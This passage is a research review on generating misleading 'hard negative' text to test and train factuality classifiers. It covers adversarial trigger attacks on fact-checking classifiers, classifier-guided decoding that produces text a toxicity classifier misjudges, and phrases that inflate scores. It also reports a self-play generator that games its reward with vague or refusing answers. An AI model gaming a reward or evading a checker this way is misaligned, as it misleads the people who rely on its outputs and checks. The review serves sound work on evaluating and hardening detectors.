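"Activity" leads to the supported sentence and still comes up half the time, but "level" is now three times as likely as it was with the source alone. If "level" comes up, the model with the source may well continue with "of enzyme M". That sentence reads well, but the source reports a change in the enzyme's activity, not its amount. The text stays fairly fluent because each version of the model continues from all the words so far, whichever version produced them.

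In a sentence of ten tokens, the chance that every token comes from the model with the source is (1 − α)¹⁰. That is 35% for α = 0.1 and only 0.1% for α = 0.5. Duong and colleagues illustrate the effect with a table of South Carolina's governors, which lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as number 76, in office from December 1, 1874:

| α | What the generated text states |
|---|---|
| 0 | Chamberlain was the 76th governor, in 1874. |
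| 0.1 | The same, and Chamberlain was the first governor elected by popular vote. |
| 0.2 | Chamberlain was the 19th and final governor, until 1876. |
| 0.4 | Chamberlain was the first woman elected governor in the United States. |
| 0.5 | Chamberlain was the 7th governor, from December 1974, and also a US Representative. |
| 0.8 | A Japanese amateur astronomer made a discovery in 1995. |

The text at α = 0.1 is probably the most useful for testing a classifier, since it adds one plausible detail to a correct statement. But many other sentences generated at such a low α will be fully supported, and the method cannot identify them. With a higher α, sentences labelled unsupported are more likely to be labelled correctly, but they are also easier for a classifier to detect.

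Duong and colleagues settled on α values between 0.4 and 0.6, but for a different purpose, which was to train the writing model to prefer each reference text to its unfaithful counterpart. Low values made the two texts so similar that training lowered the probability of both, and the model began to repeat itself. High values made them so easy to tell apart that the model learned very little.

In between, the training raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's average AlignScore from 56 to 65 out of 100 on news summaries and from 47 to 58 on medical summaries. AlignScore is an encoder that rates how well a source supports a text. People who compared 125 pairs of table descriptions found the new model's version more faithful in 40% of cases and the ordinary fine-tuned model's in 15%, with the rest tied. The AlignScore gains may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Duong and colleagues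 also used AlignScore to choose α, and on news the new model tended to copy parts of the article.

These results are about the writing model and don't show how hard the negatives are for a classifier. But Duong and colleagues did run AlignScore on the negatives. Its score on news summaries fell as α rose, then levelled off well above zero, even for text unrelated to the article. They suspect that nobody had tested AlignScore on completely irrelevant text.

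*RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) reused the method for search engines that answer an ambiguous query with a clarifying question. The question should be based on passages the search engine has found, so the unfaithful version should be a good question about something the passages do not mention. A general model without the passages often didn't write a question at all, so Kebir and colleagues fine-tuned that model as well, on pairs of queries and questions, and set α to 0.7.

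The change made a clear difference on ClariQ, one of the four datasets tested. With negatives from the fine-tuned version, the final model scored 52.4 on AlignScore and 55.8 on a measure of how much of the passages' content it used. With negatives from the general model, it scored 50.8 and 50.7, both below its scores of 51.3 and 53.2 before training on any negatives. For biomedical conclusions, the equivalent would be a model that has learned to write conclusions but is given only the names of the two entities, so it would write in the right style but have to guess the finding.

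### Keeping the topic and changing the meaning

In BioNLI, the constraints are supposed to make the sentence false. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) instead uses NeuroLogic's constraints to keep a film review about the same things, while a different model changes its sentiment from negative to positive or the reverse. The rewritten reviews were intended as extra training data for sentiment classifiers.

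A program first picks out the concepts in a sentence, mostly nouns, and makes each one a required phrase. A version of GPT-2 further trained only on reviews of the opposite sentiment then generates a new sentence. The search is unchanged and starts from the opening of the original sentence. One version of the method keeps only the first word, and another keeps the longest opening that a sentiment classifier rates as neutral. From "The motorcycle is the worst part in the game", the first version produced "The best part of the game is the motorcycle chase sequence".

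To see what the constraints contributed, Howard and colleagues also ran the retrained models without NeuroLogic, giving them only the first word. Both measures of similarity to the original run from 0 to 1:

| Version | Overlap in wording (BLEU) | Similarity in meaning (MoverScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening and constraints | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| First word and constraints | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| First word, no constraints | 0.03 | 0.07 |

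Without constraints, the model effectively wrote a new review. On every test except ordinary reviews from the film site IMDB, classifiers trained on these reviews did worse than classifiers trained on the version with the neutral opening and constraints. But that version also kept more of the original sentence, so the constraints may not explain the whole difference. A fairer test would have used the version that kept only the first word.

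The labels were poor. Howard and colleagues read 50 outputs of each version and found the intended sentiment in 46% of those with the neutral opening and 40% of those with only the first word. The figures for two older methods that swapped or deleted single words were 28% and 24%. The standard was strict, since an ungrammatical sentence counted as a failure, but Howard and colleagues were right not to use the texts as a test set. They report that one sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 80.5% on original sentences to 56.8% on the version with the neutral opening. If 54% of those texts had kept their old sentiment, a perfect classifier would have scored 46%, so the fall is little evidence of how difficult the texts were.

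This method would be hard to apply directly to factuality. A model can learn to write positive reviews because a review's sentiment doesn't depend on any other text, but whether a sentence is supported depends on the source, so a model can't learn to write "unsupported sentences" in the same way. Howard and colleagues mention a similar obstacle for question answering, where the correct answer depends on the question.

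The direction of an effect might be an exception. One could train a model on conclusions in which a substance raises something and another on conclusions in which it lowers something, then generate text with whichever model contradicts the abstract and require the output to name both entities. This would be a freer version of BioNLI's antonym edits.

### Adding the classifier's score

None of the methods so far takes into account which sentences a particular classifier gets wrong. A more direct approach is to let the classifier take part in the search and favour text that it misjudges. The best-documented case concerns toxicity. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *TOXIGEN*, used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half of the prompts contained toxic examples for the model to imitate and half contained benign ones. About 14,000 of the statements came from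 a search they call ALICE, which scores each possible next token w by

λ_L · log P_model(w | text so far) + λ_C · log P_classifier(target label | text so far, w)

The aim is to generate a toxic statement that the classifier labels benign, or a harmless one that it labels toxic. After a toxic prompt, the search therefore favours words that raise the classifier's probability for the benign label, and after a benign prompt it favours words that raise the probability for the toxic label. Both weights were 0.5.

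Hartvigsen and colleagues compared generation with and without the classifier directly, producing one statement each way from each of 62 toxic and 63 benign prompts. People then rated all 250 statements.

| Result | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Statements the classifier misjudged | 16.8% | 26.4% |
| Toxic prompts that gave a toxic statement | 67.7% | 40.3% |
| Benign prompts that gave a benign statement | 95.2% | 92.1% |
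| Average toxicity after toxic prompts, from 1 to 5 | 2.97 with the classifier, down from 3.75 | |

The search produced 12 more statements that the classifier misjudged but 17 fewer toxic ones. That loss would matter greatly in a dataset that took its labels from the prompts, because the share of statements that did not match their prompt rose from 18% to 34%, and many apparent classifier errors would have been labelling errors. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that the same search can make a model's output less toxic, which was mostly its effect here.

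The comparison is flawed because the statements without the classifier came from random sampling and those with it came from a beam search, which may account for some of the difference. Results differed in a larger set of ratings, for 8,960 statements. With the classifier, 67% of the statements from toxic prompts were toxic, compared with 58% without it. The classifier misjudged 59% of the toxic statements from its own search and 27% of the other toxic statements. This set shows that the labels need not get worse, but it is less suited to showing how the classifier's score affects the output for a given prompt, because the two groups did not share the same prompts.

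### Why the search drifts

A text can get the same high "benign" score whether the classifier is wrong or the text really is benign, so the search can't favor the classifier's errors. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, most of the text it scores as benign is benign, and the search will tend to find that text.

The same holds for factuality. Suppose a generator writes many sentences, of which a share u is unsupported. The classifier accepts a share m of the unsupported sentences and a share a of the supported ones. Among the sentences it accepts, the share of real hard negatives is

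u · m ÷ ( u · m + (1 − u) · a )

If 60% of the sentences are unsupported, and the classifier accepts 10% of those and 90% of the supported ones, then only 14% of the accepted sentences are unsupported. With a better classifier that accepts 2% of the unsupported sentences, the figure drops to 3%. This calculation is for choosing among finished sentences. A search chooses word by word and also weighs the language model's own probabilities, but the classifier still steers it towards supported text.

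Even when most labels in a set of negatives are correct, keeping only the sentences that a classifier accepts as supported can leave mostly mislabeled ones. In BioNLI's expert check, 84% of the labels were correct. If a classifier that accepts 90% of supported sentences and 10% of real negatives filtered such a set, only 37% of the sentences it accepted would be real negatives. The sentences that look hardest therefore most need a human check.

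### Trying to keep the label

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) encountered this drift in fact-checking and tried to stop it. They attacked an encoder trained on FEVER, a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, by searching for triggers, which are single words that change the classifier's verdict when placed in front of many different claims.

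Trying every word on every claim would take too long, so the method uses the classifier's gradient, which shows how its error changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. Let e_w be those numbers for a word w, let e₀ be the numbers for the current trigger, and let L be the classifier's loss for the verdict that the attacker wants, which is low when the classifier gives that verdict. The method picks

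w = argmin over w of (e_w − e₀)ᵀ ∇L

This method finds strong triggers, but eight of the top 18 are negations such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". Adding one to the front of a supported claim can turn it into a claim that the evidence refutes, in which case the classifier is right to change its verdict.

Atanasova and colleagues therefore added a second term to the search, which favours trigger words that keep the claim's meaning similar, as rated by a separate model. Almost all the negations disappeared from the top triggers, and the remaining triggers were much weaker. When the attack tried to make the classifier label supported claims as refuted, the original triggers had cut its F1 score from 0.94 to 0.06, but the new ones cut it only to 0.70. Much of the original attack's apparent success had probably come from triggers that changed the claim's meaning.

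A claim with a stray word in front of it is an implausible sentence, so the next step was to have GPT-2 write new claims. The model had been trained to write a claim with a given label that included a fitting word from a list of triggers. It received the evidence and five triggers. A program then discarded every claim that contained no trigger or that an NLI model assigned to the wrong label.

Even after this filter, the labels were unreliable. Two annotators labelled 156 claims made with the similarity term and 156 made without it, and a third settled disagreements. The intended labels had a macro F1 of 60.7 with the term and 56.6 without it, measured against the annotators' verdicts. Each set was meant to contain 52 refuted claims, but the paper reports only 28 in the set made with the similarity term. One claim meant to be refuted, "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region", is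 nearly meaningless. The annotators' agreement with each other was modest, at 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The similarity term probably helped so little because it only affects the choice of triggers. GPT-2 then writes a new claim, so it has no original claim whose meaning it must keep, and the label depends on GPT-2 and the NLI filter. Such a filter also throws out correctly labelled claims that the NLI model misclassifies, which are likely to be among the hardest for other classifiers too.

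The attack still exposed real weaknesses in the classifier, whose macro F1 was 0.87 on the original claims and 0.64 on the claims made with the similarity term, apparently scored against the annotators' labels instead of the intended ones. Atanasova and colleagues could report this result only because people had read every claim. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, review 38 attacks that work by changing or inventing claims. They consider an attack effective only if it keeps the text fluent and the label consistent, but find that the field has no common framework for evaluating attacks.

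### A factuality classifier in the decoder

A limited literature search found no study that uses a factuality classifier inside the decoder to produce unsupported text that the classifier accepts. In the closest work, Yang and colleagues train a generator to write hallucinations that are hard to detect, but this changes the model rather than the decoding search.

Researchers put such classifiers in the decoder for the opposite purpose, to reduce errors. NLI models normally evaluate finished sentences, but a search has to compare unfinished ones. Some earlier methods completed a temporary summary for every candidate token and evaluated that, which took a lot of computation. *PrefixNLI* (2025) evaluates the unfinished text directly. *HaloProbe* (2026) takes a similar approach to image captions, using a detector to estimate how likely each mentioned object is to be correct. The search keeps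 the candidate with the best score.

Reversing the sign in a search like this would produce mostly easy negatives, errors that the classifier can already detect. To find hard ones, the search would need one condition that makes the sentence false and another that favours sentences the classifier accepts.

One could combine BioNLI's swapped role markers with a classifier's score. But some supported sentences also satisfy the marker constraints, such as "Enzyme M did not change the level of compound K", and the classifier's score would steer the search towards them. Banning "not" would rule out that sentence, though the model might still write that M "had no effect on" K. A better classifier would steer the search towards such sentences more reliably, so the constraints would have to exclude more of them.

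The table compares the methods, including BioNLI's. The last column shows how often people agreed with the intended labels. These figures come from different tasks and standards, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | What it controls | What secures the label | Model access needed | Labels people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word constraints (BioNLI) | Which marked names appear | The required strings, if no supported sentence can contain them | Next-token probabilities | 21 of 25 |
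| Mixing models (SCOPE) | How many tokens come from a model without the source | Nothing for any single sentence, though a higher α makes an error likelier | Single tokens from two models with the same vocabulary | Not measured |
| Constraints and a retrained model (NeuroCounterfactuals) | Topic, through required words, and sentiment, through the model | The model's training on texts with one label | Next-token probabilities from a model one can fine-tune | 23 of 50 |
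| Classifier score in the search (ToxiGen) | How the classifier rates the text | Only the prompt, while the classifier's score pulls the other way | Probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, and classifier scores for unfinished text | 25 of 62 after toxic prompts, 58 of 63 after benign ones |
| Trigger words (FEVER claims) | Which words known to mislead the classifier appear | A similarity term and an NLI filter | The classifier's gradients, and a generator one can fine-tune | Macro F1 of 60.7 on 156 claims |

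## Does training on generated negatives make a better classifier?

Training on generated negatives usually improves a classifier, by about one to six points on benchmarks of real, human-labelled errors. The gain can disappear when those errors differ from the generated ones, and part of it may only reflect a better threshold between accepting and rejecting. BioNLI is inconclusive because its balanced training set added few constrained negatives and its test negatives came from the same methods as its training negatives. The evidence therefore comes from other generators, many built for news summaries.

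### The limits of swapped names

The usual training data around 2020 was FactCC, a set of news sentences in which a program had inserted errors by rule, such as swapping names, numbers and pronouns, adding "not", or repeating words. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) trained some classifiers on data of this kind and others on the tenth-best sentence from a paraphrasing model's beam search, assuming that a paraphrase ranked that low would often contain an error.

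The classifiers' balanced accuracy was over 90% on new examples from their own generator. It was between 64% and 77% on real, human-labelled summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and between 51% and 54% on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on negatives and the share of supported sentences that the classifier accepts, so guessing scores 50%.

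The types of error explain much of this. In the sample that Goyal and Durrett examined, 60% of the errors in XSum summaries were invented content, while most errors in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries distorted content from the article. Swapped names and pronouns did not closely resemble either type. But real errors have the same limitation when used as training data. The best classifier trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries reached 79% on XSum but only 56% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

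### Refilling a masked summary

Falsesum (Utama et al., 2022) uses a language model to write the false sentence. A program splits the article and a sentence from its human-written summary into events and participants, and shuffles these phrases into two lists. It also blanks out parts of the summary sentence. In training, the model has to restore the original sentence from the lists and the blanked version, so it learns to fit phrases together smoothly.

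To produce negatives, the program removes the correct phrases from the lists, so the model has to fill the blanks with other material from the article. One summary sentence reported that two Pennsylvania judges had pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges. Without the correct phrases, the model wrote "Many of the children face federal fraud charges." A code in the input switches the model to a second mode, in which it invents details. For this mode, the program removes the correct phrases during training too.

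Utama and colleagues trained classifiers on an ordinary NLI dataset alone, with 100,000 Falsesum examples added, and with 100,000 FactCC examples added. Across four benchmarks of human-labelled summaries, the average score was 74.2 with Falsesum, 69.0 with FactCC and 51.4 with neither. Falsesum and FactCC also differ in their supported sentences, which are human-written summaries in Falsesum and reworded article sentences in FactCC, so the negatives may not account for the whole difference in scores.

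Falsesum helped most with summaries that took nearly all their wording from the article. The classifier trained on FactCC tended to accept these whether or not they were correct, and scored close to 50% on them. Hard negatives should fix this weakness. Leaving out the negatives that rearranged the article's own material lowered the score by 5.0 points, while leaving out those that added invented material lowered it by only 2.2. Utama and colleagues attribute this difference to the benchmarks, which consist mostly of CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

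Falsesum's labels were about as noisy as BioNLI's. Utama and colleagues read 200 of the negatives and found that 86% of the rearranged ones and 81% of the invented ones were inconsistent with the article. This much label error evidently does less harm in training than in testing. A hypothesis-only baseline scored 69% on Falsesum and 82% on FactCC, so Falsesum's false sentences were harder to recognise by their wording than FactCC's, though still far from indistinguishable from true ones.

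### Guessing from a masked article

In *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2022) masked some of the names and noun phrases in both the article and its summary, then trained a summariser to restore the summary from what remained. Given a new masked article, the summariser has to guess the hidden facts and often gets them wrong.

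When the program hides too few phrases, many of the "negatives" are true, but hiding too many produces negatives that have little to do with the article. In the summary of one article about a tropical storm, the forecast was for little change in strength. The model repeated that forecast when the program hid 40% of the article's phrases, but at 80% it wrote "A significant increase in strength is forecast for Thursday." Setting SCOPE's α involves the same compromise. The best classifier came from hiding 60% of the phrases in the article and 80% of those in the summary.

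Training on these negatives gave an average balanced accuracy of 73.9 on four benchmarks of CNN and Daily Mail summaries, compared with 68.2 for training on FactCC's. On three XSum benchmarks, it gave no improvement (60.9 compared with 61.2). Lee and colleagues suggest this is because they generated all their negatives from CNN and Daily Mail articles.

### Changing the source instead of the sentence

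Both 2022 methods falsify the sentence and leave the source intact. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) mostly keeps the claim and changes the source, using prompted large models. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when combined, and then it writes a document that includes all the sentences. A second document omits one of the sentences and so should no longer support the claim. Another part of the dataset starts from real documents. A program deletes one sentence at a time, and GPT-4 judges which facts the rest still supports.

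The same claim can therefore have either label, depending on the document, so a classifier can learn little from the claim's wording alone. Annotators checked 40 examples from each part and agreed with 80% of the labels in one and 78% in the other.

Tang and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model with and without 14,000 of these examples. They tested both versions on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets of human-labelled claims, most of them generated by recent language models. Training on the examples raised average balanced accuracy from 59.9 to 74.7. But when they chose the best cut-off for each dataset, the scores were 69.1 and 75.1, a gain of six points. More than half of the original gain therefore came from a better fit between the model's scores and the default cut-off. That fit is useful to anyone who has no labelled data for choosing a cut-off, but it doesn't make the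 model better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, found the claims in this dataset too simple. In their GPT-4o analysis, 71% of the claims from real documents depended on a single relation in the source, compared with 43% to 51% of claims that language models wrote in ordinary use. They had GPT-4o list the relations in a document, selected chains of three or four, and had it write a claim covering each chain. GPT-4o then deleted one of the relations from the document to make the negative. No model judges the label, but it is correct only if GPT-4o actually removes the relation and nothing else in the document implies it.

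Lei and colleagues added these examples, and others based on questions that require several facts, to MiniCheck's training data. With tuned cut-offs, one encoder's average score on LLM-AggreFact rose from 74.1 to 77.2, and two other models each gained about one point. They trained each model only once, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

### A generator that adapts

A fixed generator makes a limited range of errors, which become easy to detect once the classifier has learned them. Hallucination Self-Play, which Yang and colleagues published in July 2026, therefore trains the generator too. The generator and classifier start as copies of the same small language model. The classifier first learns from human-labelled examples. The generator receives an instruction to write a plausible but wrong answer, along with a question and passages from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require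 several facts to answer.

The classifier judges each answer ten times, with some randomness in its output. If c is the share of these verdicts that catch the error, the generator's basic reward is

r = 1 − c if c > 0, and r = 0 if c = 0

An error that the classifier catches once in ten attempts earns 0.9, and one that it always catches earns 0. An error that it never catches also earns 0, because the classifier could not learn from it. Training compares several attempts at the same example and reinforces the better ones, so at least one attempt must succeed.

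This reward invites the same drift towards supported text as classifier-guided decoding, so Yang and colleagues check each answer with two gates:

- **Missing answer:** the response doesn't contain the correct answer, which HotpotQA supplies. A program looks for the exact words, and the original model looks for other names for the same thing.
- **New name:** the response contains a named entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages.

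A response has to pass at least one gate to earn the basic reward. The generator then found another loophole, which was to refuse or to write something vague that contained no correct answer and no error. Asked in which year a chemist died, for example, it could reply only that the chemist was active in the mid-19th century. Such responses now cost it a point. The full reward is

r_G = −1 if the response is trivial, r if it passes a gate, and 0 otherwise

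The gates check names and known answers, not meaning. Suppose the source is the one about compound K and enzyme M, and the question is which enzyme compound K affected. "Compound K lowered the activity of enzyme P" passes both gates. "Enzyme M lowered the level of compound K" fails both even though the source contradicts it, because it contains the correct answer and no new name. The gates therefore do not push the generator toward role reversals, the error BioNLI's main constraints were meant to produce. A supported answer can also pass the second gate, for instance by spelling out a name that the passages only abbreviate.

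### Training in turns

Each round of self-play has four steps:

1. The classifier stays fixed while the generator trains on the reward above.
2. The improved generator stays fixed and writes false answers. A program keeps those with a positive reward.
3. The original model writes supported answers to balance them. A program filters these against the known correct answers.
4. The classifier trains on the mixture and earns 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

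The next round starts with the improved classifier, so errors that it has learned to catch no longer earn the generator much.

Yang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the version of LLM-AggreFact that Seo and colleagues had cleaned. As a control, they gave the classifier the same amount of training with a generator that never changed. The scores are macro F1:

| Stage | Adapting generator | Fixed generator |
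|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| After round 1 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| After round 2 | 84.4 | 73.6 |

After one round, the classifiers with the fixed and changing generators differed by half a point, which is too little to mean much without repeated runs. After the second, the classifier with the fixed generator had lost almost ten points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains over several rounds come from the changing generator and not from extra training. The control supports this, but it is stronger evidence that too much training on one generator harms the classifier. Stopping after one round with the fixed generator would have left it only 1.1 points behind the full method.

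In the second round with the fixed generator, scores fell from 77 to 58 on XSum summaries and from 84 to 63 on meeting summaries, but by less than two points on claims from Wikipedia. The generator wrote only answers to questions, so the classifier may have become too specialised in question answering. With the adapting generator, scores rose over the two rounds on eight of the eleven datasets. They fell on RAGTruth, from 93.5 to 88.1, although the classifier's first training examples had come from that dataset.

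A second experiment gives better evidence that the classifier learned to check responses against their sources. A 7-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning had an average F1 score of 70.1 on the full RAGTruth test after training on human labels, and 74.3 after three rounds of self-play. The largest gain was on descriptions of structured data, which self-play never included. Recall on these rose from 61% to 77%, while precision fell from 88% to 86%. For every 100 flawed descriptions, the classifier caught 16 more and raised about four more false alarms, so it had not simply become stricter. A version that listed errors without reasoning did better on the full test, scoring 78.9 after training on human labels and 80.5 after one round of self-play.

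### What happened without the gates

Yang and colleagues also removed the safeguards and read ten responses from each version of the generator:

| Version | Really unsupported | Average reward | Responses with a positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 of 10 | 0.288 | 91 of 500 |
| No penalty for trivial answers | 7 of 10 | 0.333 | 277 of 500 |
| No gates | 0 of 10 | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |

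Without the gates, the hallucination rate fell to 0%, so training on the generator's supported answers as negatives would have taught the classifier to reject correct text. Ten responses are enough to show that removing the gates lowers the rate, since the 95% Wilson intervals don't overlap (60% to 98% with the gates, 0% to 28% without them). They aren't enough to show that the penalty for trivial answers improves the labels, because the difference between nine and seven out of ten could easily be due to chance.

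The average reward of 1.000 doesn't fit the published formula, under which the reward is at most 0.9 with ten verdicts and zero if the classifier never flags the answer. The version without gates may also have lacked the rule that sets the reward to zero when c is zero. If so, the experiment removed both protections, and the gates alone may matter less than it suggests. Some check would still be necessary, because even with the rule, a supported answer that the classifier wrongly flags once in ten attempts would receive a reward of 0.9.

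### Better checking or the generator's habits?

Testing a classifier on new examples from the generator used in training doesn't show whether it compares sentences with the source or just recognises patterns in the generator's output. This is how Goyal and Durrett's classifiers could score over 90% and then fail on real summaries. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks, also warn that scores on artificial errors may not carry over to natural ones. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) studies detectors that use a language model's internal states, and recommends training on one dataset, testing on another and comparing the results with those of very simple classifiers.

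Testing a classifier on errors written by a different model can show whether it relies on the style of the model that wrote its training errors. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, trained classifiers on errors that a Qwen model had inserted and tested them on errors from a Mistral model and a Llama model. On the first of its three tasks, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the classifiers had not relied much on Qwen's style. But all three models followed the same instructions and list of error types, so the classifiers could still have learned patterns that these produce in any model's errors.

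Tang and colleagues varied how they generated the training data. A model trained on claims with errors inserted by a simple method did worse than chance on the documents that GPT-4 had built from pairs of sentences. Models trained on examples from either of the two full methods did better on the other method's examples than any of the existing classifiers tested, so they had learned something more general.

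In practice, a classifier has to catch real errors, but these can be scarce. Annotators for *HalluPeer* found 20 errors in 1,161 real reviews from a 2024 conference. A classifier trained only on artificial errors caught all 20, with a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the classifier also flagged about 250 sound reviews. The training carried over to real errors, but a user would need to check many false alarms.

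The most direct way to test whether a classifier checks a claim against its source, rather than relying on the claim's style, is to keep the claim and change the source. Lei and colleagues took claims from Wikipedia that depended on several sentences in a cited document, and deleted some of those sentences so that the document no longer supported the claim. A classifier is right about a pair only if it accepts the claim with the full document and rejects it with the shortened one. The claim's style can't help, because the claim is the same both times. The middle column below is calculated from their published figures.

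| Model and training data | Claims accepted with the full document | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MiniCheck | 71% | 24% |
| RoBERTa, FactCG | 45% | 24% |
| DeBERTa, MiniCheck | 70% | 27% |
| DeBERTa, FactCG | 76% | 34% |
| Flan-T5, MiniCheck | 78% | 29% |
| Flan-T5, FactCG | 71% | 32% |

The new training data made DeBERTa better at checking claims. It accepted more of the supported claims and judged more pairs correctly. RoBERTa did not improve. Lei and colleagues point out that the share of its acceptances that depended on the deleted evidence rose from 34% to 54%, but the number of pairs it judged correctly did not change. The share rose because the model accepted far fewer supported claims.

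All six results are poor, since a coin flip for each document would get 25% of the pairs right. The models usually gave the same verdict with and without the evidence. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because the annotators could have missed other sentences that supported a claim. Even so, these classifiers score well above chance on the same kind of claim in the ordinary benchmark, so a classifier can do well there even when its verdicts depend little on the evidence.

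The same test would work for constrained decoding. One could pair "Enzyme M lowered the level of compound K" with the original source and with another that reports this effect. A classifier that had only learned to recognise the generator's style would reject the sentence both times. BioNLI pairs each abstract with several sentences but doesn't pair a sentence with several abstracts, so this test would require new source texts.

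## How do current factuality classifiers do on misleading text?

The best factuality classifiers of 2026 score about 86 out of 100 on the main benchmark of natural errors, but nobody seems to have published a current model's recall on BioNLI's constrained negatives. The closest substitutes are stress tests, in which researchers deliberately alter a text and measure how the scores change. Several classifiers have done badly on these, though the tests below all used older or smaller models.

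### BioNLI since 2022

Yang and colleagues ran 56 models on BioNLI in 12 languages as part of their study of medical language models. On the English version, GPT-5 answered 73.4% correctly, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B 70.6%, and the older GPT-4o 45.4%. In the test set that Bastan and colleagues describe, 78% of the sentences are negatives. If the shorter version that Yang and colleagues used has a similar mix, a program that rejected every sentence would score about 78%, higher than GPT-5.

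That doesn't mean the models misread the abstracts. The prompts in at least two of the languages had no answer option for merely unsupported sentences. Yang and colleagues also set GPT-5's reasoning effort to "minimal", although reasoning usually helped in their study. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 74.6% over all six medical benchmarks, compared with 69.2% for its counterpart DeepSeek-V3.

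As in 2022, overall accuracy shows almost nothing about how models do on the constrained negatives. Testing models on those separately would take little effort, since the dataset is public and its test set has only 102 of them, but the prompt would have to explain the role markers.

### The standings on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact, the collection of human-labelled claims used to test MiniCheck, is still the usual benchmark. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues, who developed Hallucination Self-Play, compared their classifier with several others on the cleaned version. The strongest specialised classifier was *FaithLens* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that also explains its verdicts. It was trained partly on explanations from DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a much larger model, and costs about 0.1% as much to run as OpenAI's o1.

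The published averages, 86.4 for FaithLens and 86.1 for GPT-5.2, aren't quite comparable with the average for self-play. FaithLens's average includes a twelfth dataset, HoVer, and judging by the arithmetic, the averages for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek seem to include it too. The averages below cover only the eleven datasets on which all the classifiers were tested. All scores are macro F1.

| Classifier | Average of 11 datasets | CNN and Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries | Meeting summaries |
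|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.8 | 84.9 | 79.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 86.4 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, prompted | 84.8 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 91.4 |
| Hallucination Self-Play, 4 billion parameters | 84.4 | 71.4 | 78.5 | 83.5 |
| ClearCheck | 80.1 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 75.8 |

FaithLens, a small trained classifier, and GPT-5.2, a large prompted model, are effectively tied on average across the benchmark's eleven datasets. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of them, but it scored more than six points below FaithLens on XSum and on meeting summaries. The best score today may be higher, since GPT-5.2 is older than the GPT-5.4 that Liu and colleagues tested on scientific claims.

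### Why the average says little about designed errors

The errors in LLM-AggreFact's claims are mostly ones that language models made in ordinary use. Errors created on purpose, such as the BioNLI negatives generated with constrained decoding, could be rare or absent. Two classifiers with almost the same benchmark score could therefore perform very differently on misleading text.

Natural errors can also be easy to spot without understanding the source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as how many words the summary and source share. They called a summary easy if the network was confident and right, hard if it was confident and wrong, and medium otherwise. They also ran six factuality classifiers on the same summaries. All six did best on the easy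 ones and worse on the hard ones, and two older methods dropped the most.

The sorting exaggerates the problem somewhat. If an easy summary has the wrong label, the network will confidently predict the other label, and the summary will count as hard. The hard group therefore probably has a higher rate of label errors, which would lower any classifier's score. Still, scores on a benchmark with many easy cases partly reflect skills that don't help with constrained negatives, which share their topic and much of their wording with the source.

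### False acceptance and instability

Misleading text can cause two different failures. One is false acceptance, in which the classifier accepts a sentence that the source doesn't support. The other is instability, in which the verdict changes although the meaning has not. With S for the source, h and h′ for two sentences, and f for the classifier's verdict:

- **False acceptance:** S ⊭ h, but f(S, h) = "supported".
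- **Instability:** h and h′ mean the same, but f(S, h) ≠ f(S, h′).

In the running example, a classifier makes a false acceptance if it accepts "Enzyme M lowered the level of compound K". It is unstable if it accepts "Compound K lowered the activity of enzyme M" but rejects "Compound K did not fail to lower the activity of enzyme M".

A classifier that changes its verdict when a sentence is reworded must be wrong about one of the two versions. A stable classifier can still be wrong about both. For example, a program that accepts every sentence is perfectly stable but has zero recall on negatives. Constrained negatives test only for false acceptance, so a classifier could reject all 102 of them and still change its verdict whenever someone rewords a true sentence.

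### Phrases that add no facts

Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases that would raise a classifier's score without making any claim about the subject. They collected the summaries that each classifier scored highest, searched them for unusually common word pairs, and chose "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence stating that the summary entails information in the document.

Four of the six classifiers (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) scored the phrases on their own over 0.2 points higher than real summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is partly defensible, since a phrase with no content can't contradict the source. But adding a phrase to the end of a summary also raised the summary's score, by 0.10 to 0.15. In one hand-picked example, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a claim about the British release date of the PlayStation 4 and 0.76 to the same claim followed by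 a neutral sentence. In another, MiniCheck's score for a claim about water having "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

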